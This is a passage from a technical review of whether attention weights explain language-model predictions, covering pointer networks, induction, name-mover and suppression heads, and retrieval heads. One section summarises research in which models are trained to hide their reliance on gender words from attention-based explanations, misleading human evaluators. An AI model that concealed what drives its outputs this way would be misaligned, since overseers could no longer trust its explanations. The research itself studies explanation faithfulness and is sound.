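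Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second model's weights. They took this as evidence that ordinary training puts attention on useful words. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the weights of a model that takes the verdict from the state at "was" would do badly on this test even if they showed exactly where the model had found it.

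Later work raises problems for both sides. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that the second model had to reproduce the first model's mistakes too, which probably made their attention more similar. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that, on question answering and inference between sentences, the same training method failed to produce different attention.

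Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide what they relied on. They added a penalty to the loss for attention to a chosen set $I$ of words:

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} a_i\Big)$$

In one task, a model decides from a short biography whether a doctor is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most of the surgeons were men, and the researchers removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender more predictive. An LSTM model put half of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr." and reached 96.4 percent accuracy, compared with 93.3 percent when these words were hidden. Training with the penalty on attention to these words reduced that attention to below 0.01 percent, and accuracy was 96.7 percent.

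Pruthi and colleagues showed the attention pictures to three graduate students. The students thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the original model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. They trusted the manipulated model's pictures almost as much as the original's, rating them 2.67 out of 4 against 3.00, even though the manipulated pictures misrepresented how the model made its predictions.

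To trace the information, the researchers used a task in which only the pronouns reveal a person's gender. When they set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, the manipulated LSTM was still right more than 99 percent of the time, while the accuracy of a model that attended directly to word vectors fell to about 50 percent. The LSTM had evidently carried the gender information into neighbouring hidden states, so it could use that information without attending to the pronouns.

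They also trained networks with soft attention to copy random sequences of up to 32 tokens. Normally 98.8 percent of the attention fell on the token to be copied. With the penalty this dropped to 27.3 percent, yet the networks still copied every token correctly. In some of the manipulated models, the attention was one or two positions off.

### The same swaps in a pointer

None of these papers tested a pointer, so we have to work out from the formulas how far their objections apply. Suppose that in the story about the Fed, the gate is 0.3 and the pointer gives 0.5 of its weight to the first "Yellen", 0.3 to the second, 0.1 to "Janet" and 0.1 to other words. Suppose also that the vocabulary distribution gives both names almost no probability.

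| Change to the pointer's weights | Copy probability of "Yellen" | Final probability of "Yellen" | Final probability of "Janet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Move 0.5 from the first "Yellen" to "Janet" | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Move 0.5 from the first "Yellen" to the second | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

Moving a weight of $\delta$ from one word to a different word lowers the first word's copy probability by $\delta$ and raises the second's by $\delta$. Jain and Wallace measured the change in a prediction as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. By that measure, the copy distribution changes by exactly $\delta$ and the final prediction by $(1-g)\,\delta$. To stay within their limit of 0.01 in this example, we could move at most 0.014 of the weight between different words. If no word in the window occurred twice, the divergence between the old and new weights would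 be at most 0.01, out of a possible 0.69. The swap objection therefore fails for the question of which word the pointer supplied.

The limit is looser when the pointer contributes little to the prediction. With a gate of 0.98, the pointer contributes only 2%, so half of its weight could move from one word to another without changing the prediction by more than 0.01. If a neural cache contributes 10%, a tenth of its weight could move.

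The objection holds in full between two occurrences of the same word. If all the weight is on the first "Yellen" and we move it to the second, the divergence reaches its maximum and the prediction does not change. Jain and Wallace had to search for such swaps and accept small changes in the output, but in a pointer every repeated word provides one with no search and no change in the output.

Their own question-answering examples are close to this case. In one, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. Moving the attention to the other "garden" changes the output by 0.003. Another uses a news story about a minister who found a camera overlooking a shop's changing room. Moving the attention from her name in the sentence about her visit to her name in a later sentence changes the output by 0.005. Wiegreffe and Pinter found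 this unsurprising, since an LSTM's state after processing a word usually reflects that word. A person, however, would treat only the second "garden" as evidence of where Sandra is.

The weights in a pointer record which "Yellen" it drew on, but they cannot show that the prediction depended on that occurrence. Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether a trained model would ever produce the alternative weights. A trained pointer seems likely to, because the loss counts only the total for each word and training tends to reinforce whichever occurrence already has the most weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same classifier from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. Doing this with a pointer might well produce models that copy the same name from different places.

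Repetition also affects the removal test. If we set the weight on the first "Yellen" to zero and rescale the rest, the second "Yellen" gets 0.6 and "Janet" gets 0.2. The model still predicts "Yellen", so the largest weight looks unimportant. Removing both occurrences gives "Janet" half of the copy distribution and changes the prediction. A fair test would remove all occurrences of a word together. It should also record probabilities, since Serrano and Smith warn that almost anything might change a language model's top choice, which makes such a change too coarse a measure.

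The penalty that Pruthi and colleagues used to hide a model's use of certain words under soft attention could not hide copying in a pointer, because a pointer's weights are its copy probabilities. If a token occurs once and gets 27.3 percent of the weight, its copy probability is 0.273. A model could avoid the penalty only by producing the word, such as a name, in some other way. The pointer sentinel model would have to put the weight on the sentinel and recover the name from the LSTM's hidden state. The news summariser could avoid the penalty more easily, by attending to a word next to the name, passing the name to the vocabulary distribution through the context vector, and raising the gate. This would show in the gate value but not in a plot of the weights alone.

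### Where the match is and why it matched

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that in soft attention over long texts, one set of weights can always be swapped for another without changing the output. For example, if three positions have the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 as their values, putting all the weight on the middle position gives an output of 2, and so does splitting it equally between the outer two.

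If a head attends to $n$ positions and its values have $d$ entries, there are at least $n-d-1$ independent ways to shift weight without changing the output. In BERT, the transformer that Brunner and colleagues studied, $d$ is 64, so a text of 100 tokens allows at least 35 such shifts. For a pointer, the number of independent shifts is the number of positions minus the number of different words. A window of 100 positions with 70 different words allows 30, and each moves weight only between occurrences of the same word.

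Brunner and colleagues also measured how much of each hidden state in BERT comes from the token at its own position. They calculated how strongly the state responds to small changes in every input token and expressed the token's own effect as a share of the total. The median share was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share in 30 percent of cases. Still, a simple learned transformation could identify the original token from its final state 93 percent of the time. A state can therefore retain its token's identity even when most of the influence on it comes from other tokens.

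For soft attention, this mixing makes it less clear what the model retrieved. A pointer copies the word at the chosen position whatever else the state there contains, so mixing affects why the position matched but not which word the pointer copies from it.

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, one marking surnames and one marking women, and the query after "Ms." is (2, 2). The state at "Yellen" is (1, 1), because the LSTM has just read "Janet", and it scores 4. The state at "Powell", after "Jerome", is (1, 0) and scores 2. If these are the only two candidates, "Yellen" gets a weight of 0.88. Half of its score comes from "Janet", even though "Janet" is pale in the picture. If the story had said "John Yellen", the two surnames would have had equal weights.

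### Attention weights as predictors of ablation

Transformers have many attention heads, often hundreds, and much recent research is on how to combine their weights to predict the effects of ablation. A plain average can miss a lot. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that was instructed not to use a certain word. The average attention to that word was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The averages barely differed between success and failure, but attention may still have mattered, because averaging over heads could hide a single head that made the difference.

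Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let ablations determine which heads to trust. For a piece $s$ of the input, their method, AT2, computes the score

$$\tau(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the piece, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and blocked attention to a random half of the input tokens, 32 times for each example. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted how likely the model was to produce the same answer after each ablation. A new text needs no further ablations.

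In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, has to find a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football report. One head in layer 19 attends to the three distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two other heads attend to apparently unrelated words. The plain average of attention over all heads is highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

Tests on question answering and summarisation gave similar results. For Phi-3.5-mini, average attention predicted the effects of ablation poorly, while AT2 did about as well as methods that run many ablations on every new text. Since AT2 learns from ablations and the tests also use ablations, its success shows that attention weights contain enough information to predict ablation effects, but not that any one head's weights are a faithful explanation.

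Removing random halves of the text also handles repetition better than leaving out one word at a time. Suppose an article contains the answer twice and either mention is enough for the model. Deleting one mention alone has no effect, so both would score zero. With random removal, the answer always remains in the text when the first mention is kept, and remains half the time when the first mention is removed. The first mention therefore scores 0.5, the difference between the two rates, and so does the second. But AT2 scores a new text from attention alone. If the heads it relies on attend only to the first mention, it will score the second near zero, so the problem of which occurrence gets the credit could return.

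Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, divide credit using a lookup much like the neural cache. They store each context token with a vector for the text before it, then let the entries nearest to the current point in the answer vote on the next token. A token's score is its Shapley value, its average effect on the outcome of the vote over all possible subsets of the stored tokens. Interchangeable occurrences get equal credit, so if only two entries vote and both contain "Yellen", each gets half. However, the scores explain the vote of a separate lookup. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish between text that influenced a model's statement and text that supports it, and a high TokenShapley score is better evidence of support than of influence.

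Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't distinguish inputs that support a prediction from inputs that count against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input with the most attention and checked whether the model became less confident in its prediction. Confidence rose in 31 percent of cases for restaurant and business reviews, 28 percent for news topics and 40 percent for questions about images. In those cases, the input with the most attention had counted against the prediction. A pointer's weight can only add to the copy probability of its own word, whereas some heads in GPT-2 lower the probability of the word they attend to.

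Gradients, which the 2019 studies used as a standard for judging attention, have problems too. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations based on attention and on gradients in seven language models. In 18 of 56 English combinations of model, task and method, deleting the words that an explanation ranked highest gave results worse than chance, and most of these failures involved gradients. This weakens the comparisons with gradients by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith, though not the results from leaving words out. Attention was also uneven in *ICE*. In GPT-2, its win rate was 71 percent on news topics and 44 percent on film reviews (chance is 50 percent). *ICE* also found practically no correlation between how well an explanation matched human judgement and how faithful it was.

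The dispute is still open. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the status of attention weights contested and notes that the earlier studies mostly tested classifiers. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they measure substitutes, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

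*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes defining faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions. The explanation must predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained to handle them. The 2019 swaps fail the second condition because nobody had trained those classifiers to work with shuffled attention weights.

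When only a pointer's weights change, it matters less whether the model ever produced such weights in training, because the final probabilities are a weighted sum and moving weight has the same effect either way. But deleting "Yellen" from the text also changes the later hidden states, and with them the query, the gate and the vocabulary distribution. Those changes cannot be predicted from the original weights.

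## Copying heads in GPT-2-sized models

A standard transformer copies names well without a pointer or gate. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so every prediction involves 144 sets of attention weights. None of these weights is the probability of outputting a token. Each head uses its weights to average vectors and adds the result to the hidden state, where later layers can build on it or cancel it. A plot of one head's attention therefore shows where the head took information from, but not how that information affected the prediction.

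### Where a head looks and what it writes

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how to treat these two matters separately. A transformer keeps a hidden state for each position, which they call the residual stream. Every attention head adds a vector to it, and so does every feed-forward layer (a layer that processes each position on its own). Because the components only add, the final score of a word is a sum with one term per component, apart from a rescaling step before the output. The term for a single head is

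$$\Delta z_w = \sum_i a_i \,\left(u_w \cdot W_O W_V x_i\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$ when the head reads it, $u_w$ is the output vector of word $w$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that belong to the head. The attention weights come from two other matrices, which compare the current hidden state $x_t$ with the earlier ones:

$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_i\right)$$

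The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the head's query-key circuit, which determines which positions it attends to, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ form its output-value circuit, which determines what it outputs. Training can change either circuit without changing the other.

In a transformer head, unlike in a pointer, the effect of an attention weight of 0.8 on "Yellen" depends on the term in brackets, which the attention plot doesn't show. If that term is 5, the head adds 4 to the score of "Yellen", which multiplies its odds against any other word by about 55. If the term is −5, the head divides those odds by the same factor, and if it is 0, the head doesn't change them.

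Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers without feed-forward layers. With only one layer, each circuit becomes a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the score of whatever token they attended to, so its attention mainly copied tokens.

Splitting the work between two circuits also causes errors. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and makes "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever it does. This supports "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because what the head writes depends only on the word it attends to. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the tables.

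The attention plots show each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at that position. Many heads attend to the first token when nothing else matches, and the value vector there is short, so the multiplication shrinks those weights in the plot. The adjusted plot shows how large a vector the head moved, but not whether the head made a word more or less likely, because a length has no sign.

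### An induction head on a repeated name

If "Janet Yellen" appears in the story about the Fed and "Janet" appears again later, a transformer can predict "Yellen" using two attention heads in different layers.

The earlier head attends from each position to the one before it and writes information about that word into the hidden state. The hidden state at the first "Yellen" therefore records that the previous word was "Janet". When the model reaches the second "Janet", the later head compares a query computed from that word with keys computed from these records. The first "Yellen" matches, so the head attends to it, and its output-value circuit raises the score of "Yellen". Elhage and colleagues call the later head an induction head. A transformer has to learn this one-word offset, which is built into the neural cache.

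An exact match of this kind would not help after "Ms.", because "Ms." did not come before "Yellen" the first time. The mark would have to contain something broader, for instance that the previous word referred to a woman.

In a plot of the induction head's attention, "Yellen" is dark and the first "Janet" is pale, although the match depends on that "Janet". The plot of the earlier head shows only that it always attends to the previous word. Elhage and colleagues point out that someone who read the two plots separately would understand what the induction head copied but misunderstand the earlier head's role. Gradients may also fail to reveal the dependence on "Janet". Once the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one position, a small change to the key there hardly alters the weight, so the gradient assigns little importance to "Janet". The gradient rankings in the 2019 dispute would have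 the same weakness here.

Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times to check that the heads were matching tokens and not relying on familiar phrases. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence. In a later correction, the researchers reported that two of the induction heads in their example also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is slightly more complicated than they first described.

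Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this test to define induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. On repeated random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score. They then asked how much of a transformer's use of context these heads account for, and measured use of context as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

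In transformers with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that perplexity is a third lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer transformers, which cannot combine two heads in this way, did not form induction heads and showed little of the improvement.

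The models' predictions for individual words changed as copying would suggest. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became much better at finishing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

A shared timing could have another cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key one position earlier:

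$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right)k_{j-1}$$

A single layer can then match on the previous word without help from another head. With this change, one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement, and deeper models showed it sooner. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all the benefit of later context.

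They had no such ablations for their largest models, and only about 15 snapshots of training. They also suggest that the models may have learned to combine layers at that point, which could have produced induction heads and other uses of context at the same time.

Later ablations in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extend the causal evidence to somewhat larger models but also narrow the claim. Removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions of artificial token sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Removing the induction heads from a model with 3 billion parameters made its predictions much worse, but they stayed above chance.

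*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that "function vector" heads matter more than induction heads on tasks that a prompt demonstrates with a few examples. The output of these heads represents the task that the examples illustrate. They overlap little with induction heads and lie slightly deeper in the model. This result is compatible with that of Olsson and colleagues, who measured how loss falls over a long text, where repeating earlier text helps much more than it does on such tasks. But accounts of in-context learning now seem to have given induction heads too large a role.

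*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy text exactly, from concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of a multi-token word and copy the word's meaning. Concept induction heads are important for translation, where their attention plots would highlight a token that never appears in the output.

The number of induction heads also depends on whether other parts of the model can copy. Godey and Artzi counted them in transformers with 1.7 billion parameters, using random sequences that repeat after 128 tokens. Ordinary transformers had 13 to 15 induction heads, while those with a copying component had 4 outside that component. The transformers with the copying component also predicted the repeated half better.

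### Mary, John and the final word

In ordinary sentences, choosing which name to copy can take more steps. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the name that occurs once.

Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the model scored the right name above the other one 99.3 percent of the time. The average difference between the two scores was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name's average probability was only 49 percent, because words such as "the" could also follow. That is probably why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model on this task.

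Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced a head's direct contribution to the final scores with the contribution it would have made if the sentence had contained three unrelated names, and recorded how the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" changed. After finding the heads that mattered, they used the same method to find which earlier heads those depended on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

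It begins at the second "John", where several heads detect that the name has occurred before. Two of them are induction heads, which here mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than copy a word. At the final "to", four "S-inhibition" heads read this information and change the queries of the name-mover heads, which would otherwise also attend to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

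| Heads | Where they look from the final "to" | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | "Mary" (average weight 0.59) | A higher score for the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | "Mary" | A lower score for the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | The second "John" (average weight 0.51) | A signal that steers name movers away from "John" |
| Backup name movers | Varies; half of them resemble name movers | A higher score for "Mary", mainly when the name movers are missing |

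In a plot of a name mover's attention, "Mary" is dark and the second "John" is pale. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The attention to "Mary" therefore depended on the second "John", even though the plot makes that word look irrelevant.

They also tested the account by changing the text. If the model predicts "Mary" because "John" is repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. After they inserted a sentence in which Mary had a good day, the model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" in 23 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent. Merity and colleagues did not run a similar test on their picture of "Iverson".

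### The same attention with the opposite effect

Three heads in GPT-2 small did most of the copying of "Mary", and two others, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, counteracted them. These two are heads 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), counting from zero. Like the name movers, they attend to "Mary" from the final "to".

To see what each head writes, Wang and colleagues passed the hidden states of many names through its output-value circuit. For each name mover, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. For the negative heads, the figure was 98 percent after the sign of their output was reversed. The attention plots of a name mover and of head 10.7 don't show on their own which one raises the score of "Mary".

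Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, diagrammed the model's processing of the same sentence by converting each head's output into a ranking of the vocabulary. Head 10.7 ranks "Mary" last, and the combined output of the attention heads in layer 10 even favours "John". But after the model adds that output to the output of earlier layers, the resulting hidden state corresponds to a probability of almost 93 percent for "Mary". The diagram shows whether a head promotes or suppresses a word, and also that one layer's output may be a poor guide to the final answer.

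Head 10.7 lowers the score of the right answer in sentences about Mary and John, which makes it look like a defect if one studies only those sentences, but it can help prediction on other text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined the head on ordinary web text. In one example, the text is "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love", which has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

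Head 10.7 attends to "love" because the model is already predicting that word. Readers usually assume that attention leads to the prediction, as it does in a pointer.

McDougall and colleagues tested both circuits of the head on GPT-2's whole vocabulary. For the output-value circuit, they calculated how token scores would change if the head attended only to a given token. For 84.7 percent of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most. For the query-key circuit, they compared a query representing a strong prediction of a given token with the keys for the entire vocabulary. The predicted token's key was the best match in 95.7 percent of cases. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token the model had just read, so the head responds to predictions and not simply to repeated words.

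These calculations use idealised inputs, in which a position contains information about only one token. McDougall and colleagues therefore also ran the model on real text with most of the head's functions removed. They kept its response to the 5 percent of context tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and only the part of that response that lowered those same tokens. Everything else they replaced with averages. They then compared the change in the model's predictions, $D_{\text{kept}}$, with the change when they replaced the head's whole direct effect, $D_{\text{removed}}$:

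$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Restricting both where the head attends and what it writes preserved 76.9 percent. Restricting only where it attends preserved 95.2 percent, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1 percent. Most of the unexplained remainder therefore comes from what the head writes besides making the word it attends to less likely.

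This kind of suppression improves the model's predictions on average. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues could not explain why such heads form. They suggested, among other possibilities, that models first learn to copy too readily and later learn to correct this, and they proposed looking at snapshots from training.

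Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this with the sentences about Mary and John and found the suggested order. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published training snapshots. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model got worse than chance, ranking the right name above the wrong one in 31.7 percent of sentences, while its loss on ordinary text kept falling. At that point a group of heads was already copying "John", the repeated name. They confirmed the copying by replacing the information those heads read at the first "John" with that of another name, which made the heads support the other name instead.

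The head that would later suppress "John" gave the second "John" less than 1 percent of its attention at the low point, 85 percent a thousand training steps later, and 93 percent by the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin put the fully trained parameters of this one head into the early model, the model began to favour "Mary", and the score difference moved 35 percent of the way to its final value. In two larger versions, it moved 68 and 41 percent of the way. The head's attention and influence grew together, though only the transplant could establish the influence.

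This suppressor helps with the task, while head 10.7 in GPT-2 small hinders it. Both make the model less likely to predict the name they attend to, but they attend to different names. Dahiya and Blondin found the same sequence of copying first and suppression later in two separately trained GPT-2 models, but they do not claim that it explains why training produces suppression.

Suppressing heads must have uses other than correcting an earlier layer. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a copying head and a suppressing head that attend to the same tokens but work in parallel, so the suppressing head has no access to the copying head's output. It still seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's result.

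A recent chat model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, also shows some evidence of suppression. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) looked at questions where adding a negation makes the model abandon its original answer. In one head, restoring only the contribution from the answer tokens to its value before the negation raised the probability of the original answer by about 14 percent. Fully restoring five such heads shifted the balance between the two answers by 21.4 percent on a normalised scale, compared with 2.1 percent for random heads.

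### Heads that take over after an ablation

To measure what the name movers contribute, Wang and colleagues removed all three. The gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5 percent. Other heads, which had done little before, now copied "Mary". The researchers suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

McDougall and colleagues found that the negative heads also compensate when the name movers are removed. When the name movers no longer predict "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress, so it stops lowering the score. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the compensation. Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more once the name movers are gone.

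An invented example shows how much the responses of other heads can distort an ablation. Suppose the name movers add 5 to the lead of "Mary" over "John", and the negative heads respond by subtracting 2, for a net lead of 3. If removing the name movers also stops the negative heads from responding, the lead falls to 0, so the measured effect of the name movers is 3 even though they added 5. If backup heads then add 2.8, the measured effect is only 0.2, and the main copying heads appear to contribute almost nothing.

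A small effect after ablating a head is therefore weak evidence that the head did little in the intact model. Pointers have a similar problem when words are repeated, but the alternatives are visible in the same attention plot. In a transformer, the alternatives may be in other heads whose attention looked irrelevant until the ablation.

The same problem limits how completely anyone can describe a circuit. The 26 heads found by Wang and colleagues still produced 87 percent of the full model's score difference when every other head was replaced by averages. But a search found combinations of heads whose removal made the circuit's score difference diverge from the full model's by up to 3.09, compared with an original score difference of 3.56.

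### Context against memory without a gate

An ordinary transformer's closest equivalent to a gate is two sets of heads, one that favours a word from the context and another that favours a memorised word.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for copying heads by giving models prompts that contradicted what they had memorised. For example, they told a model that the capital of Poland is London, then asked it for the capital of Poland. Pairing every country with every wrong capital gave 62,992 prompts. Pythia models were more likely to give the memorised answer ("Warsaw" in this example) if their training text mentioned the country often, and larger models gave the memorised answer more often overall.

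In the version with 1.4 billion parameters, Yu and colleagues calculated how much each of the 384 heads added to the score of the memorised capital compared with the one in the prompt. They then picked a head that favoured memorised capitals and multiplied its value vectors by −0.7, which flipped 86 of 100 test cases from the memorised answer to the one in the prompt. They had chosen the head and the factor on these cases, so the full set is the better guide. On the full set, answers from the prompt rose from 26 to 86.2 percent, and memorised answers fell from 43 to 4 percent.

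This intervention changes only the head's output. The head's attention plot for the same text would be identical before and after, because its attention weights depend only on earlier layers.

A negative factor also reverses the head's effect. If the head had added 2 to the lead of "Warsaw", removing it would reduce that lead by 2, while a factor of −0.7 would reduce it by 3.4 because the head would then shift the output toward "London". A gate between 0 and 1 cannot produce this reversal. The result shows that one head's output can control the answer, but it overstates how much the answer normally depends on that head.

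Amplifying the same head had only a weak effect, raising memorised answers from 43 to 50 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that much of the memorised knowledge is in the feed-forward layers, which this method does not change. The head also specialised in geography. On statements about other subjects, such as which company developed a computer chip, the same intervention produced fewer answers of both kinds and more invalid ones.

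Ortu and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that favour the true answer over a false one in the prompt, and called them factual recall heads. Two of them, 10.7 and 11.10, are the negative heads from the sentence about Mary and John. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), Campregher, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment to test whether these heads recognise falsehoods or suppress copying in general.

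A typical prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian and then begins the same sentence again. GPT-2 gave the true answer in 4 percent of 10,000 such prompts. When the researchers multiplied the two heads' attention weight on the false word by 10, the figure rose to 53 percent, while changing random heads in the same layers had little effect. They then replaced the false answer in the prompt with the true one. Amplifying the heads now made correct answers fall below 70 percent, so the heads were suppressing whatever word the model was about to copy rather than recognising falsehoods.

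The heads did not supply the true answer themselves either. In many prompts the subject contains the answer, as when an organisation has "Australia" in its name. When the heads were amplified, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71 percent of those prompts but in only 23 percent of the others. Much of the apparent recall was therefore copying from elsewhere in the sentence.

Campregher and colleagues also found that a head's role can change with the subject. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, one head favoured the word in the prompt when the answer was a place, and the memorised word when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it. Unlike a gate, which has the same meaning for every word, these heads have to be tested on each subject separately.

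Even a head that reliably selects the right words from the context may not determine the answer. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, studied how 24 models with up to 72 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions. In the middle layers they found heads whose queries match the end of the correct option, whatever its letter. They chose the best head using a small set of questions with known answers, then used its matches to answer new ones. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, this was up to 27.4 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. Removing such heads reduced the models' accuracy almost to chance, so the models do use them, but later layers often overrode a correct choice.

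An ordinary attention plot can miss that choice. Tulchinskii and colleagues compared queries and keys before the model adjusts them for position, and the option with the best match did not always receive the most attention.

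## Retrieval heads in long-context models

The circuit that explains how GPT-2 small completes one short sentence has 26 heads. Many current models have a thousand heads or more and process tens of thousands of tokens, so researchers usually start by scoring heads to choose which ones to examine. The best-known score measures how often a head attends to the same token that the model outputs.

### Counting copied tokens

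In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) based their score on a test called needle in a haystack. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that only this sentence answers. One needle gives eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best activity in San Francisco.

While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the position with its highest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds the token that the model is outputting. The retrieval score of a head $h$ is the share of the needle's tokens for which it gets credit:

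$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that the head copied. If the needle has 10 tokens and the head copies 7 of them, its score is 0.7.

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They call a head a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1. In the final version of the paper (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), they report that 3 to 6 percent of heads qualify in models from four families. Fewer than 1 percent score above 0.5, and 45 to 73 percent score zero.

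The score depends only on which position has the highest attention weight. A head that gives the right token a weight of 0.4 and the first token of the text 0.5 gets no credit, while a head that gives the right token 0.01 gets full credit if no other token has more. The score also doesn't measure what the head writes. A suppressing head like 10.7 in GPT-2 small could therefore get a high retrieval score while making the model less likely to copy the token.

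### Masking the heads

Masking, which removes a head's output, tests whether the model needs the head. When Wu and colleagues masked the 20 highest-scoring heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the model scored 63.6 on the needle test, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random heads. Masking 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of the total, brought the scores of all three models in the comparison below 50.

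Masking more retrieval heads changed the errors. At first the model gave incomplete answers, such as naming the park but not the sandwich. Later it invented answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Unmasked models sometimes failed too. In those cases the retrieval heads either attended to the wrong passage or put most of their attention weight on the first token of the text.

Wu and colleagues also masked heads in a Mistral chat model with 7 billion parameters. On questions about recent news articles, masking 50 retrieval heads lowered its F1 score by about 9 points, and masking 100 lowered it by about 23, while masking random heads had little effect. On school mathematics problems that the model solved step by step, the contrast was less clean:

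| Heads masked | Accuracy, retrieval heads masked | Accuracy, random heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| 50 | 22.1% | 34.4% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 21.3% |

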